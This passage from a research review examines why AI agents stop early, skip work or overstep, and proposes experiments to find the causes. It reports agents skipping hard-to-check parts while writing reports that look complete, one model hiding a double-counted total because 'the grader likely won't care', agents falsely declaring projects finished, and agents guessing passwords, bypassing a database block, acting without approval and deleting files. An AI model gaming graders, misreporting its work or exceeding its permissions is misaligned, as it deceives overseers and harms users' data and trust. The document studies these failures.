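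Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens and, according to Redwood Research, often finished just before running out. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. This large shift is good evidence that the size of the window affects when a model stops, although the model changed too.

Opus 4.6's behaviour fits less well, because it stopped long before its limit. It may have carried over a habit from training with shorter windows, or seen few tasks of that length in training. Dang and colleagues' terminal agents also behaved differently depending on how much of each example trajectory they had seen. Greenblatt considers a third possibility, that stopping before compaction is sensible because a summary loses information the agent needs. Losing information can do harm, as the Claude Code bug that erased old reasoning did. But an agent that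 stopped for that reason could say so, whereas these agents said the work was complete.

### Graders that check only part of the task

If a grader never checks some part of a task, training gives the agent no reason to do it. The effect depends on whether the agent can predict what the grader will check. Suppose a task has ten parts and the grader checks three at random. An agent that skips one part passes 70% of the time and one that does everything always passes, so training still favours the full task. If the grader always checks the same three parts, doing the other seven adds no reward, and with even a slight length penalty the agent scores higher by skipping them.

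The parts that Greenblatt saw agents skip were usually harder ones that a program couldn't easily check, and the final report made the work look complete. A grader that relied on the report would have rewarded both the skipping and the misleading report. Wen and colleagues had already shown this effect on a small scale with a model they rewarded only for passing the simplest tests.

There is also some direct evidence that models take account of graders. Anthropic used a tool that translates Opus 5's internal activations into short text descriptions. While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. In its reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the description "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the task had referred to a grader. The final report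 gave the doubled total and didn't mention the overlap.

Anthropic applied this tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an earlier version of Opus 5, so the example doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The descriptions could also be wrong. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader, in ways that departed from the task's purpose, in about 0.1% of training episodes. In its visible reasoning, Opus 5 tried to please graders less often than the other models Anthropic compared. There is no public information on how much of a task commercial graders usually check.

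Partial grading explains what a model chooses to skip better than any other cause on Greenblatt's list. It also explains why a model might skip work and then admit it when asked, since that question may never have come up during grading. Partial grading doesn't by itself explain stopping near the context limit, but the worked example above shows how the two could combine.

### Loops, handover notes and endings

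Agents sometimes get stuck repeating the same action, and developers have good reason to train against this. In version 2.0, Li and colleagues found that runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower. Greenblatt suggests that agents trained this way could also learn to avoid anything that resembles being stuck, including a long stretch without progress.

Repetition can also be useful, for example when an agent reruns a test after each change. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet on the group of mostly original tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol improved more between the first and third hours and finished slightly ahead. Training that punished repetition too broadly could therefore make an agent less persistent. But there is no evidence that this has happened, and a length penalty would also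 make agents quit when progress stalls.

When several agents work on one project, a mistaken claim of completion can spread. Greenblatt has repeatedly seen one agent finish its own part and write in the shared notes that the whole project is done, after which later agents believe it, sometimes despite evidence to the contrary. Another Claude model, which Anthropic had review its assessment of Opus 5, reported preliminary evidence that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (agents to which it has delegated work) without verifying them.

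Greenblatt doesn't know why "the project is done" should spread more easily than "much more work is needed". The selection effect may be one reason. An agent that reads in a handover note that more work is needed does some and then updates the note, but if it reads that the project is finished, the process can end before anyone corrects the mistake. Handover notes can therefore pass on a false claim that the project is finished, but they can't explain why an agent first made that claim or why a single agent working alone fails.

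The last suggestion is that models learn from pretraining how stories and reports end, and so stop once their own text sounds like a conclusion. People also mostly write reports about finished work, so a model that has begun a report may continue it as if the work were finished. This could explain the long lists of achievements and the check marks that Greenblatt found in reports on incomplete work. But it's a poor explanation for when agents stop, because nothing in ordinary text would make Opus 4.5 finish just short of 200,000 tokens. Developers also have many chances to change the habit in later training.

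### Agents that do too much

The same models also act without being asked. A developer told Opus 4.6 that he would run a program himself on another machine, but it began preparing to run the program anyway. In another conversation, an agent built on Opus 4.6 proposed a plan and asked whether it sounded good. The developer replied that he was busy and said goodbye, and the agent took this as permission to start.

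Anthropic reports some more serious cases. An early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. In another case, Opus 5 met a policy block while deleting rows from a live database and used a workaround without asking. Descriptions of its internal activations suggested that it assumed the user had approved the workaround, although nobody had. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that these attempts served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

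Nolan describes worse outcomes with GPT-5.6. The investor Matt Shumer said an agent deleted almost all the files on his Mac during a run of more than an hour, which he had started with fewer safety restrictions than normal. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database. According to the model's later explanation, it had deleted the data by mistake while running tests. Such a mistake needn't come from eagerness to act, so these cases are weaker evidence that the model tends to do too much.

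Agents can also make their work worse by continuing. In version 2.0, 65 runs ended more than 0.05 below the score they had reached after 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games and puzzles, where a later move can undo earlier progress, so the agent wasn't always tinkering with a finished solution. Gains were much more common than losses of this size, with 267 runs improving after the first 30 minutes. Dang and colleagues had described their terminal agents continuing needlessly too. Greenblatt found that a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive checks, but without one it still skipped parts of the task.

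### Whether one cause could produce both

Partial grading could explain both why agents leave work unfinished and why they take actions nobody requested. A length penalty doesn't readily explain the unrequested actions, since these usually use more tokens. Suppose a grader checks only whether certain tests pass. An agent then loses nothing by skipping work the tests don't cover, or by guessing a password or ignoring a restriction that keeps it from passing. If no user is available during training, asking for permission can't help it pass either.

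In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt similarly suspects that training has produced a general tendency to appear successful, made up of many separate habits rather than one coherent goal. He attributes this tendency to poor incentives when models are trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, and thinks overeager actions may have the same cause.

Stopping early and overstepping could also have separate causes. Early agents often gave up too quickly, and developers may have responded by rewarding action so strongly that later agents act when they should ask. Aditya Singhal described a similar overcorrection with length. If overcorrection is the cause, models that stop early less often should overstep more often. If partial grading causes both faults, both should be worst on tasks that are hard to check and should decline together as graders improve.

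We can't tell from Greenblatt's comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 which of these explanations is right. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often and cheated more, as we would expect from overcorrection. But he attributes most of the drop in badly incomplete tasks to the larger context window, and around the time he switched models, he also began giving agents the kinds of tasks where cheating is more common.

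## How length, effort and persistence are measured

Greenblatt relied on impressions to compare Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Researchers can measure more exactly whether a model does too little, for example by counting the words it delivers or checking whether it had finished the task when it stopped. But a poor result on any of these measures can have causes other than a lack of effort, such as limited ability, a token cap, the design of the harness or an instruction that the user can't see.

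### Requested and delivered length

The simplest measure compares what a user asked for with what the model wrote. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model requests that specified a length or a number of parts. They made each request twice, first at temperature zero (temperature controls how random the sampling is), then at a higher temperature with an added instruction to be as detailed and lengthy as possible.

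| Model and request | Words at first | Words when pushed | Parts delivered at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, five topics in quantum physics | 313 | 552 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-4o, eight problems in AI alignment | 299 | 269 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4o, a 1,000-word analysis | 326 | 988 | n/a |
| DeepSeek, topics in quantum physics | 152 | 414 | not all |
| DeepSeek, a 1,000-word analysis | 130 | 712 | n/a |

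GPT-4o's first analysis stopped at a third of the requested length. The model wrote 988 words when pushed, so it seems to have stopped early rather than reached the limit of its ability. Ma and Liu suspect that preference training made the models concise, but they didn't compare models with different training, so their results can't show the cause. They also changed the instruction and the temperature together, and appear to have taken only one answer per condition.

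Counting how many parts of a request a model completes is more informative than counting words, because a model can pad one part and skip another. The parts have to be counted directly, because other measures of completeness can miss omissions. Ma and Liu also scored each answer by how many of the expected concepts it mentioned, and GPT-4o's list of alignment problems got 0.90 out of 1 even though three of its eight items were missing.

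Giving credit only for complete answers can understate a model's ability to follow instructions. Ma and Liu cite work by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all ten instructions in a prompt only about 15% of the time. If success on each instruction is independent, a model that follows each one 83% of the time would get about the same score (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.155). The success rate doubled when the model checked its answer against the instructions and corrected it, so it was able to follow at least some of the instructions it had missed.

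Other benchmarks test length alone. LIFEBench, as *Length Value Model* (2026) describes it, combines 360 tasks with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction ("exactly", "at most" and "at least"). In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), models hit an exact target at most 5% of the time when the prompt only stated the length. Prompting them to count down as they wrote raised this to between 15% and 43% and reduced GPT-4.1's average length deviation from 22% to 6%.

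Much of the error therefore comes from losing count rather than from low effort. An exact-match score also treats an answer that is one word too long the same as one that stops a third of the way through. At the longest targets, the output cap also limits how much a model can write. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, tests only targets under 4,000 words because its base models can't write much more in one output. A short answer from such a model to an 8,192-word request isn't evidence of low effort.

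In December 2023, Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool Aider, tested directly for omitted work by giving GPT-4 Turbo 89 tasks that required it to reorganise existing code. On such tasks, the model tended to leave a placeholder comment where the original code belonged instead of writing the code out. It did this on 12 tasks when using Aider's usual edit format and on 4 when using a different one. Because the model was the same both times, the difference came from the edit format.

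### Reasoning tokens and difficulty

A model that adjusts its effort to the task should reason longer on harder problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-debated paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

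"The Illusion of Thinking" tested five reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing size. The models wrote more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to write fewer near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, even though most were far below their token limits. The decline was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If tokens measure effort, the models reduced their effort on the hardest puzzles.

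Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. Solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles also exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13.

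Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the towers of more than 12 disks, but the models still collapsed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, where listing every move takes only about 2,600 tokens. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. On River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve.

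Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the output limit, and argues that the models choose to stop. When one user repeated the experiment, the model's output included the explanation "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen offers this as a defence of the models' ability, but a model that can continue and doesn't has still stopped prematurely. A choice to stop also can't explain the illegal moves, because a model that makes a mistake at move 40 hasn't decided to stop there.

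Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though in only a few trials. They evidently knew the method, although the puzzle is famous enough that they could have memorised the program. Carrying out the method for 32,767 moves is a different task. When Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt, the models they tested failed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

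In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) got around the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat. The output limit therefore explains little of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, but some of the River Crossing failure came from unsolvable puzzles.

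The same experiment showed a problem with using total tokens to measure effort. Gemini's total fell sharply from eight disks upward, but a run that goes wrong early also ends early, so a low total doesn't necessarily indicate low effort. Counting tokens per request avoids this problem, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that this count also fell once the puzzle was too hard. When two copies of the model took turns, they solved fewer puzzles but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. Whether the model seemed to give up or persist on the same puzzle thus depended on the harness.

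*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) found a similar effect on spatial puzzles. When models gave a whole solution at once, their token use did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty. When they worked through the puzzle step by step in a simulated environment, they used more than five times as many tokens, and the number rose with difficulty. Letting them undo moves roughly doubled that number, but the stronger models did worse.

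Tests of newer models mostly don't show the decline in token use that Shojaee and colleagues reported. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on trivial puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, and three other models' accuracy fell to 1% or less. The models' average output rose over the same range, from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. *GIM* (2026) reports that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty across essentially all the models it tested.

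Failed attempts are also usually longer than successful ones. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 translated statements about logic into a formal language, the median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in all seven models they compared on mostly unsolved maths problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, averaged 39,900 tokens on failures and 18,400 on successes. But they also discuss models that give up early, so some of the failed attempts may have stopped too soon.

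These results are evidence against a general tendency to quit when a problem gets hard, but a long failed attempt doesn't necessarily involve much effort. In *OckBench* (2025), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of problems right, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right.

A model can also write more on hard problems without having judged them to be hard. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models exams with one token budget shared across all questions. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens fell from 0.33 in five-question exams to 0.11 in twenty-question exams, where the budget was tighter. In the longest exams, a question's position mattered more than its difficulty, with later questions getting fewer tokens (a correlation of −0.48), and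 its point value made little difference. The models apparently kept going once they were stuck on a hard question, but didn't set tokens aside for it in advance.

Token counts are a better guide to effort on familiar problems than on new ones. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found in an experiment with mazes that the length of the reasoning depended on how much a maze differed from those in training, not on how much computation it required. On mazes close to the training data, length did seem to follow complexity. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the larger gpt-oss model wrote more tokens on arithmetic problems that take people longer, at low, medium and high effort settings. This is compatible with the maze result because arithmetic is common in training texts.

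### Forced continuation

Counting tokens can't show whether more reasoning would have helped, so researchers also make models reason for longer. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced one way to do this in their 2025 s1 paper. The software blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", and the model carries on. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two versions of the method. One repeats this step a chosen number of times, and the other repeats it until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens.

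If accuracy rises with further work, the model had stopped too early, since it could solve some of the problems it was getting wrong. If accuracy doesn't rise, the remaining problems are probably beyond its ability. A gain doesn't show why the model stopped early, because a low effort setting, a length penalty or short training examples could each have caused it to.

Average accuracy can also hide premature stopping. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and then continues working, correcting 10 wrong answers but changing 10 right ones to wrong. Its score is still 60, although it had stopped too early on 10 of the 40 problems it first got wrong. Researchers therefore need to report how many answers changed in each direction.

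Several published results show little or no gain:

- In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model held up better than two alternatives when made to continue up to six times, but dipped at eight. A version with different training got worse throughout.
- In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), continuing made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and sometimes lowered the accuracy of one with 70 billion.
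- In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model that had trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens was allowed up to 64,000. Its accuracy stopped rising at 16,000 on two tests and at 32,000 on a third.

The last result also shows a limit of the method, since "Wait" lengthened the model's outputs by only about 2,600 tokens on average, with 64,000 available. The experiment is evidence that a little more reasoning wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't test the effect of much longer reasoning. A model may also respond to "Wait" by repeating itself, which adds tokens without adding effort.

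The opposite test cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer. *ThinkBit* (2026) did this with several versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500. The original model got 74.2% right after 1,000 reasoning tokens and 90.0% after 16,000, so the later reasoning was useful. A heavily compressed version scored 41.8% when it had to answer after 2,000 tokens but only 27.8% when it could reason for up to 32,000. On at least 14% of the problems, it could have given the right answer after 2,000 tokens but didn't when allowed to continue. The compressed model often failed to finish, which a plain accuracy score would make look like a lack of ability.

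### Abandoned lines of reasoning

A model can reason at length and still lack persistence if it keeps dropping good ideas. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They split each model's reasoning wherever it changed approach, often at a word such as "alternatively". Two other models, given the correct answer, then judged whether each line of reasoning could have led to it.

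The underthinking score is the average share of a wrong answer's tokens that come after the first promising line:

*U* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1 − *F*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ).

*N* is the number of wrong answers, *T*ᵢ is the number of tokens in wrong answer *i*, and *F*ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first promising line of reasoning. If no line was promising, *F*ᵢ equals *T*ᵢ and the answer adds nothing to the score. In one example, the QwQ-32B-Preview model produced a workable idea within its first 411 tokens, dropped it, and wrote 7,270 more before guessing. That answer's score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95.

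On AIME 2024, QwQ scored 65.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.0%, where a higher score is worse. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, R1 scored 65.4% and QwQ 58.2%, although R1 solved more of them. These comparisons are shaky because the score uses only wrong answers, and the models get different problems wrong. On AIME, which has 30 problems, R1's score is based on 8 wrong answers and QwQ's on 16.

Errors by the judges are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one promising line. But when they tested the judges on lines that had ended in a wrong answer, the judges called about 18% of them promising. If those errors were independent, the judges would find at least one promising line in 87% of answers with ten hopeless lines (1 − 0.818¹⁰). The errors probably aren't independent, but misjudgements alone could still account for much of the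 70%, and answers with more lines will tend to score worse. The judges also knew the correct answer, while the model had to decide which line to pursue without it.

The better evidence comes from an intervention that works like forced continuation within a single line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words that signal a change of approach for the first 600 tokens of each line, which cut the odds of choosing one to about a twentieth of what they had been. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, so it had been abandoning some lines too early. R1 used fewer than half as many of these words, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, so most of its changes of approach had done little harm. Simply telling R1 not to give up halfway lowered its accuracy slightly.

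*SmartSwitch* (2025) instead counts how many lines of reasoning a model drops too early. All six models it tested did this, and more often on harder problems and on those they failed to solve. But hard problems also produce more real dead ends, so frequent switching alone doesn't show that a model lacks persistence.

### Stopping rates and verified completion

For an agent, the natural measure of persistence is how often it stops when it could have continued. Suppose researchers run an agent 200 times and check its work whenever it stops. They divide each run into blocks of 20 actions. For each block, they take the runs still going at the start and calculate the share that the agent ended in that block with the task unfinished. This share is like *h*ₜ, the probability of the end-of-text token, but for the end of a whole run. The numbers below are invented.

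| Actions | Runs still going | Finished | Stopped unfinished | Cut off by the harness | Rate of unfinished stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 10% |
| 21–40 | 140 | 46 | 14 | 0 | 10% |
| 41–60 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 20% |
| 61–80 | 48 | 8 | 12 | 28 | 25% |

The number of unfinished stops falls from 20 to 12, but the rate rises from 10% to 25% because fewer runs are left. The probability that an agent with these rates gets through all four blocks without an unfinished stop is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75, or about 0.49. It would therefore abandon about half of the tasks that need more than 80 actions.

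The 28 runs that reached the harness's limit don't count as stops, because the agent was still working. Counting them would raise the last rate from 25% to 83%. Researchers also have to decide how to treat runs that end in a question to the user.

The overall rate can rise even if the agent's persistence on each kind of task stays the same. Suppose its rate is always 5% per block on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones, and three quarters of the tasks are easy. The overall rate is 10% in the first block and rises to 25% once the easy tasks are finished and only hard ones remain. Running each task many times and calculating a separate rate for each would avoid this.

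A separate measure compares claimed with verified completion to show whether the agent reports its work accurately. If the agent in the example claimed success every time it stopped, 110 of its 172 claims (64%) were true. In the last block, only 8 of 20 were.

Verified completion rates depend on the quality of the check. A test suite that covers only part of the task will count unfinished work as complete, and a very strict one will count a small mistake as an unfinished task. The rates also depend on the whole system, including the harness, the effort setting and any hidden instructions. Anthropic's word limits in Claude Code, for example, could have changed these rates without any change to the model.

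When an agent stops before finishing a task, the stop is premature only if the agent could have gone further, and the table doesn't show whether it could. Li and colleagues' second benchmark gives better evidence because an agent that wrongly claims to be finished has to continue. An agent that then completes the task had made its first claim prematurely, while one that never does may have reached the limit of its ability.

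## Experiments that could separate the causes

To find out why a model stops too early, researchers have to change one possible cause while keeping the others fixed. The table gives a result that each suspected cause predicts and a result that would count against that cause.

| Suspected cause | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus lengths | Models pretrained on longer documents write longer outputs, even after identical later training | The difference disappears after identical later training |
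| Fine-tuning examples | Outputs stop near the length of the examples, and get longer if only the examples do | Longer examples leave outputs unchanged |
| Rater preferences | Length changes during preference training, but not if preferred and rejected answers are equally long | The same change occurs with pairs of equal length |
| Update rule | Dividing by each rollout's length makes wrong answers longer | Wrong answers grow just as much without the division |
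| Length penalties | A heavier penalty causes more unfinished stops, especially on tasks longer than those in training | The rate of unfinished stops is the same at every weight |
| Partial grading | Agents skip the parts that the grader never checks | Agents skip checked and unchecked parts equally often |
| Context limits | Agents stop shortly before the window they trained with would fill | Agents trained with different windows stop at the same point |

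Several causes can act on one model, so support for one row doesn't weaken the others.

Researchers have partly tested some of these predictions. *TUDUM* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on Turkish reasoning examples of capped length. The model's average response to AIME 2024 problems fell from 7,163 words to 4,202, as predicted in the fine-tuning row, but the change of language may explain some of the drop. *Ministral 3* (2026) varied the share of long reasoning examples in a chat model's fine-tuning data. A larger share raised science and maths scores but also made the model reflect and backtrack excessively.

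The update rule alone can't determine whether outputs get longer or shorter. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths with GRPO and found that the model wrote more and more text after reaching the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO instead shrank the outputs almost to nothing.

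*Cliff* (2026) derives the rule that GRPO lengthens outputs only when correct rollouts are longer than incorrect ones. However, dividing each rollout's loss by its length can also make outputs grow when correct and incorrect rollouts have the same average length, so such groups are the best test of the rule.

### Comparing one model after each stage

The cheapest experiment requires no training. Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and researchers can give all of them the same tasks. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is well suited to this. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three lines of training that start from the same base model:

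- Think reasons before it answers. It goes through fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning.
- Instruct answers directly. It goes through the same three stages with different data.
- RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Ai2 has released Olmo 3 checkpoints from the end of each training stage, along with the training data. Its *olmo 3 post training* collection also includes checkpoints from partway through the RL-Zero runs.

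The Think model's training already provides some data on length. During reinforcement learning, its outputs got slightly shorter and then slowly longer. Ettinger and colleagues say the change was small because earlier training stages had already taught the model to reason at length. In one comparison, outputs averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000.

The preference data for Instruct strongly favoured longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs judged by GPT, the preferred answer was more than 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, and the trained model wrote much shorter answers. This supports the table's row on rater preferences. At first, the model trained with this limit scored lower on maths, but after reinforcement learning it did better than the model trained without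 it.

Researchers could compare every 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on the same 200 requests, each with a known number of parts. They would use the same sampling settings and output limit throughout, record why each output ended, and count reasoning tokens, answer tokens and completed parts separately.

The base model hasn't learned to answer requests. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) solves this by putting three worked examples in the prompt. In a study of length, the model would probably copy the length of those examples, so researchers should run it once with short examples and once with long ones.

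Researchers should also look separately at questions that every checkpoint always answers correctly, because extra length there can't be needed to get the answer right. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lengthened responses to questions the starting model already solved every time.

If the examples determine output length, Think's outputs should get much longer at fine-tuning, and Instruct's should be much shorter because its examples contain no reasoning. DPO should lengthen Instruct's maths answers more than its chat answers, since the 100-token filter didn't cover maths.

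### Stages differ in more than method

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran a similar comparison but measured the variety of outputs rather than their length. They gave 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints the same 15 sets of tasks and sampled 16 outputs per prompt. In the Think line, fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO another 4%. In the Instruct line, the figures were 38% and 23%.

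The Think and Instruct lines use the same methods in the same order, so a change at one stage may come from that stage's data rather than its method. Instruct's fine-tuning also starts from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. For these reasons, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls comparisons of public checkpoints observational.

Comparing models trained with different combinations of stages can partly separate these effects. Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO beforehand. Average scores were 70.1 after fine-tuning alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. Comparing output lengths across the same four models would show how each stage changes length and whether one stage alters the effect of the other.

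Other model families can also help. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses Apertus 1.5, which goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, so researchers can check whether an effect comes from a method or from its place in the sequence. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo 2 checkpoints at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and *Coopshift* (2026) collects base, fine-tuned and later checkpoints from seven families. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent release that covers every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

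### Pretraining on matched texts

To test the effect of pretraining texts, researchers have to train new models. They could take a collection of textbooks and put an end-of-text token either after every section or only after every chapter. Both versions would contain the same words in the same order, and if the model can read back to the start of the chapter in both, they would differ only in where documents end.

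They would then cross this with a second change. Half of the corpora would keep the worked solutions to exercises, and the other half would keep only the answers and replace the steps with explanatory text on the same topic. If that text is as long as the steps, all four corpora have the same topics, exercises and number of tokens.

All four models would then go through identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows that this is practical. It trained a treated version of OLMo 2 and a control on identical data through several later stages, with settings that differed only in details such as file names and the starting model.

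The main difficulty is that small models can barely do the tasks. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained with little compute often score no better than chance on maths and code. In their own small experiments, with up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, they instead measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. A similar measure would work for stopping. Researchers could show the model half of a solution and measure the probability it assigns to the end-of-text token, even if the model couldn't finish the solution itself.

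The models trained on chapters should write longer texts at first, but most of that difference should disappear after identical fine-tuning, as LongWriter's results suggest. Worked steps should have a more lasting effect. Models trained on them should gain more from reinforcement learning, as Gandhi and colleagues' models did.

Ettinger and colleagues saw something similar when they applied reinforcement learning to two early versions of their base model. The versions differed in midtraining, a shorter stage of training on selected texts after the main pretraining. The version with too little reasoning data didn't learn to backtrack or check its answers, and its outputs barely got longer.

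### Varying the reward and the grader

The reinforcement learning experiment would start every run from the same model and change three things:

1. The length penalty applies to no rollouts, to correct ones only, or to all of them.
2. The update divides by each rollout's length or by a constant.
3. The grader checks all ten parts of each task, the same three parts every time, or three parts at random.

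This gives 18 combinations. The tasks could be small programs with ten functions, each with its own tests. The functions that the grader always checks should share a recognisable trait, such as reading files, so that the model can learn which ones they are. A rollout would earn a reward of 1 if every checked function passed and 0 otherwise, before any penalty. Ettinger and colleagues also tried rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed, but an unfinished program then earns some reward even from a grader that checks every function.

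Training would use programs with ten functions, and the final test would use programs with forty. The main measures would be how often the model stops before finishing and how often it completes each kind of function. Researchers should also include a run with random rewards, as Ettinger and colleagues did to check for contaminated test questions. When rewards are unrelated to length, neither way of dividing should change length on average, so a steady change would have to come from something else, such as clipping.

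If partial grading causes agents to skip work, the model should skip the unchecked functions most when the grader always checks the same three and a length penalty also applies. When the grader picks three at random, the model should complete all ten kinds of function about equally often. If length penalties alone cause early stopping, they should make the model stop before finishing more often even when the grader checks every function, particularly on the programs with forty functions.

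Existing experiments cover parts of this design. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without a penalty meant to make the model concise. The average maths rollout contained 7.3 words that signal reflection without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per 1,000 characters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.21, so shorter outputs explain only part of the drop. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied only the strength of a penalty. The strongest setting made responses much shorter but limited the improvement over the starting model. At weaker settings, length grew steadily while performance first improved and then levelled off.

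*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* comes closest to the full design because it varies both the penalty and how the update averages over tokens. It also sets the output limit high enough that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceed it at the start of training, which keeps the limit from acting as a second penalty.

A length penalty can also cause GRPO to discourage correct answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers. After the penalty, the correct ones receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones receive 0. The longest correct answer, at 0.2, is below the average of about 0.26, so its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17 and training makes it less likely. Researchers should therefore record how many correct rollouts receive a negative advantage under each penalty.

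### Offering a deployed model more work

Outsiders can also test a deployed agent. They would give it 200 tasks, let it stop wherever it chose, and save its files and conversation at that point. They could then treat copies of each stopped run in three ways:

- Ask whether every part of the task is finished, without allowing more work.
- Invite the agent to continue if anything remains to be done.
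- Start the task again from the beginning, with as many tokens as the continued copy used.

The invitation to continue should be the same for finished and unfinished runs. If the experimenters gave it only after failures, as the harness in Li and colleagues' second benchmark does, the agent could tell from the invitation that its work was wrong.

Graders who don't know which treatment a copy received would score the work before and after. The main measure would be the share of unfinished tasks that the agent completes when invited to continue. Researchers would also count the finished tasks it spoils and the tokens it uses per additional task completed. The fresh start would show whether using the same tokens on a new attempt would have helped as much.

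Asking an agent whether it has finished can help show why it stopped early. If it says the work is unfinished and then completes it when invited, it probably hadn't mistaken the task for finished when it stopped. If it wrongly says the work is finished, poor checking is more likely. This isn't conclusive, because the question may prompt the agent to look at its work again.

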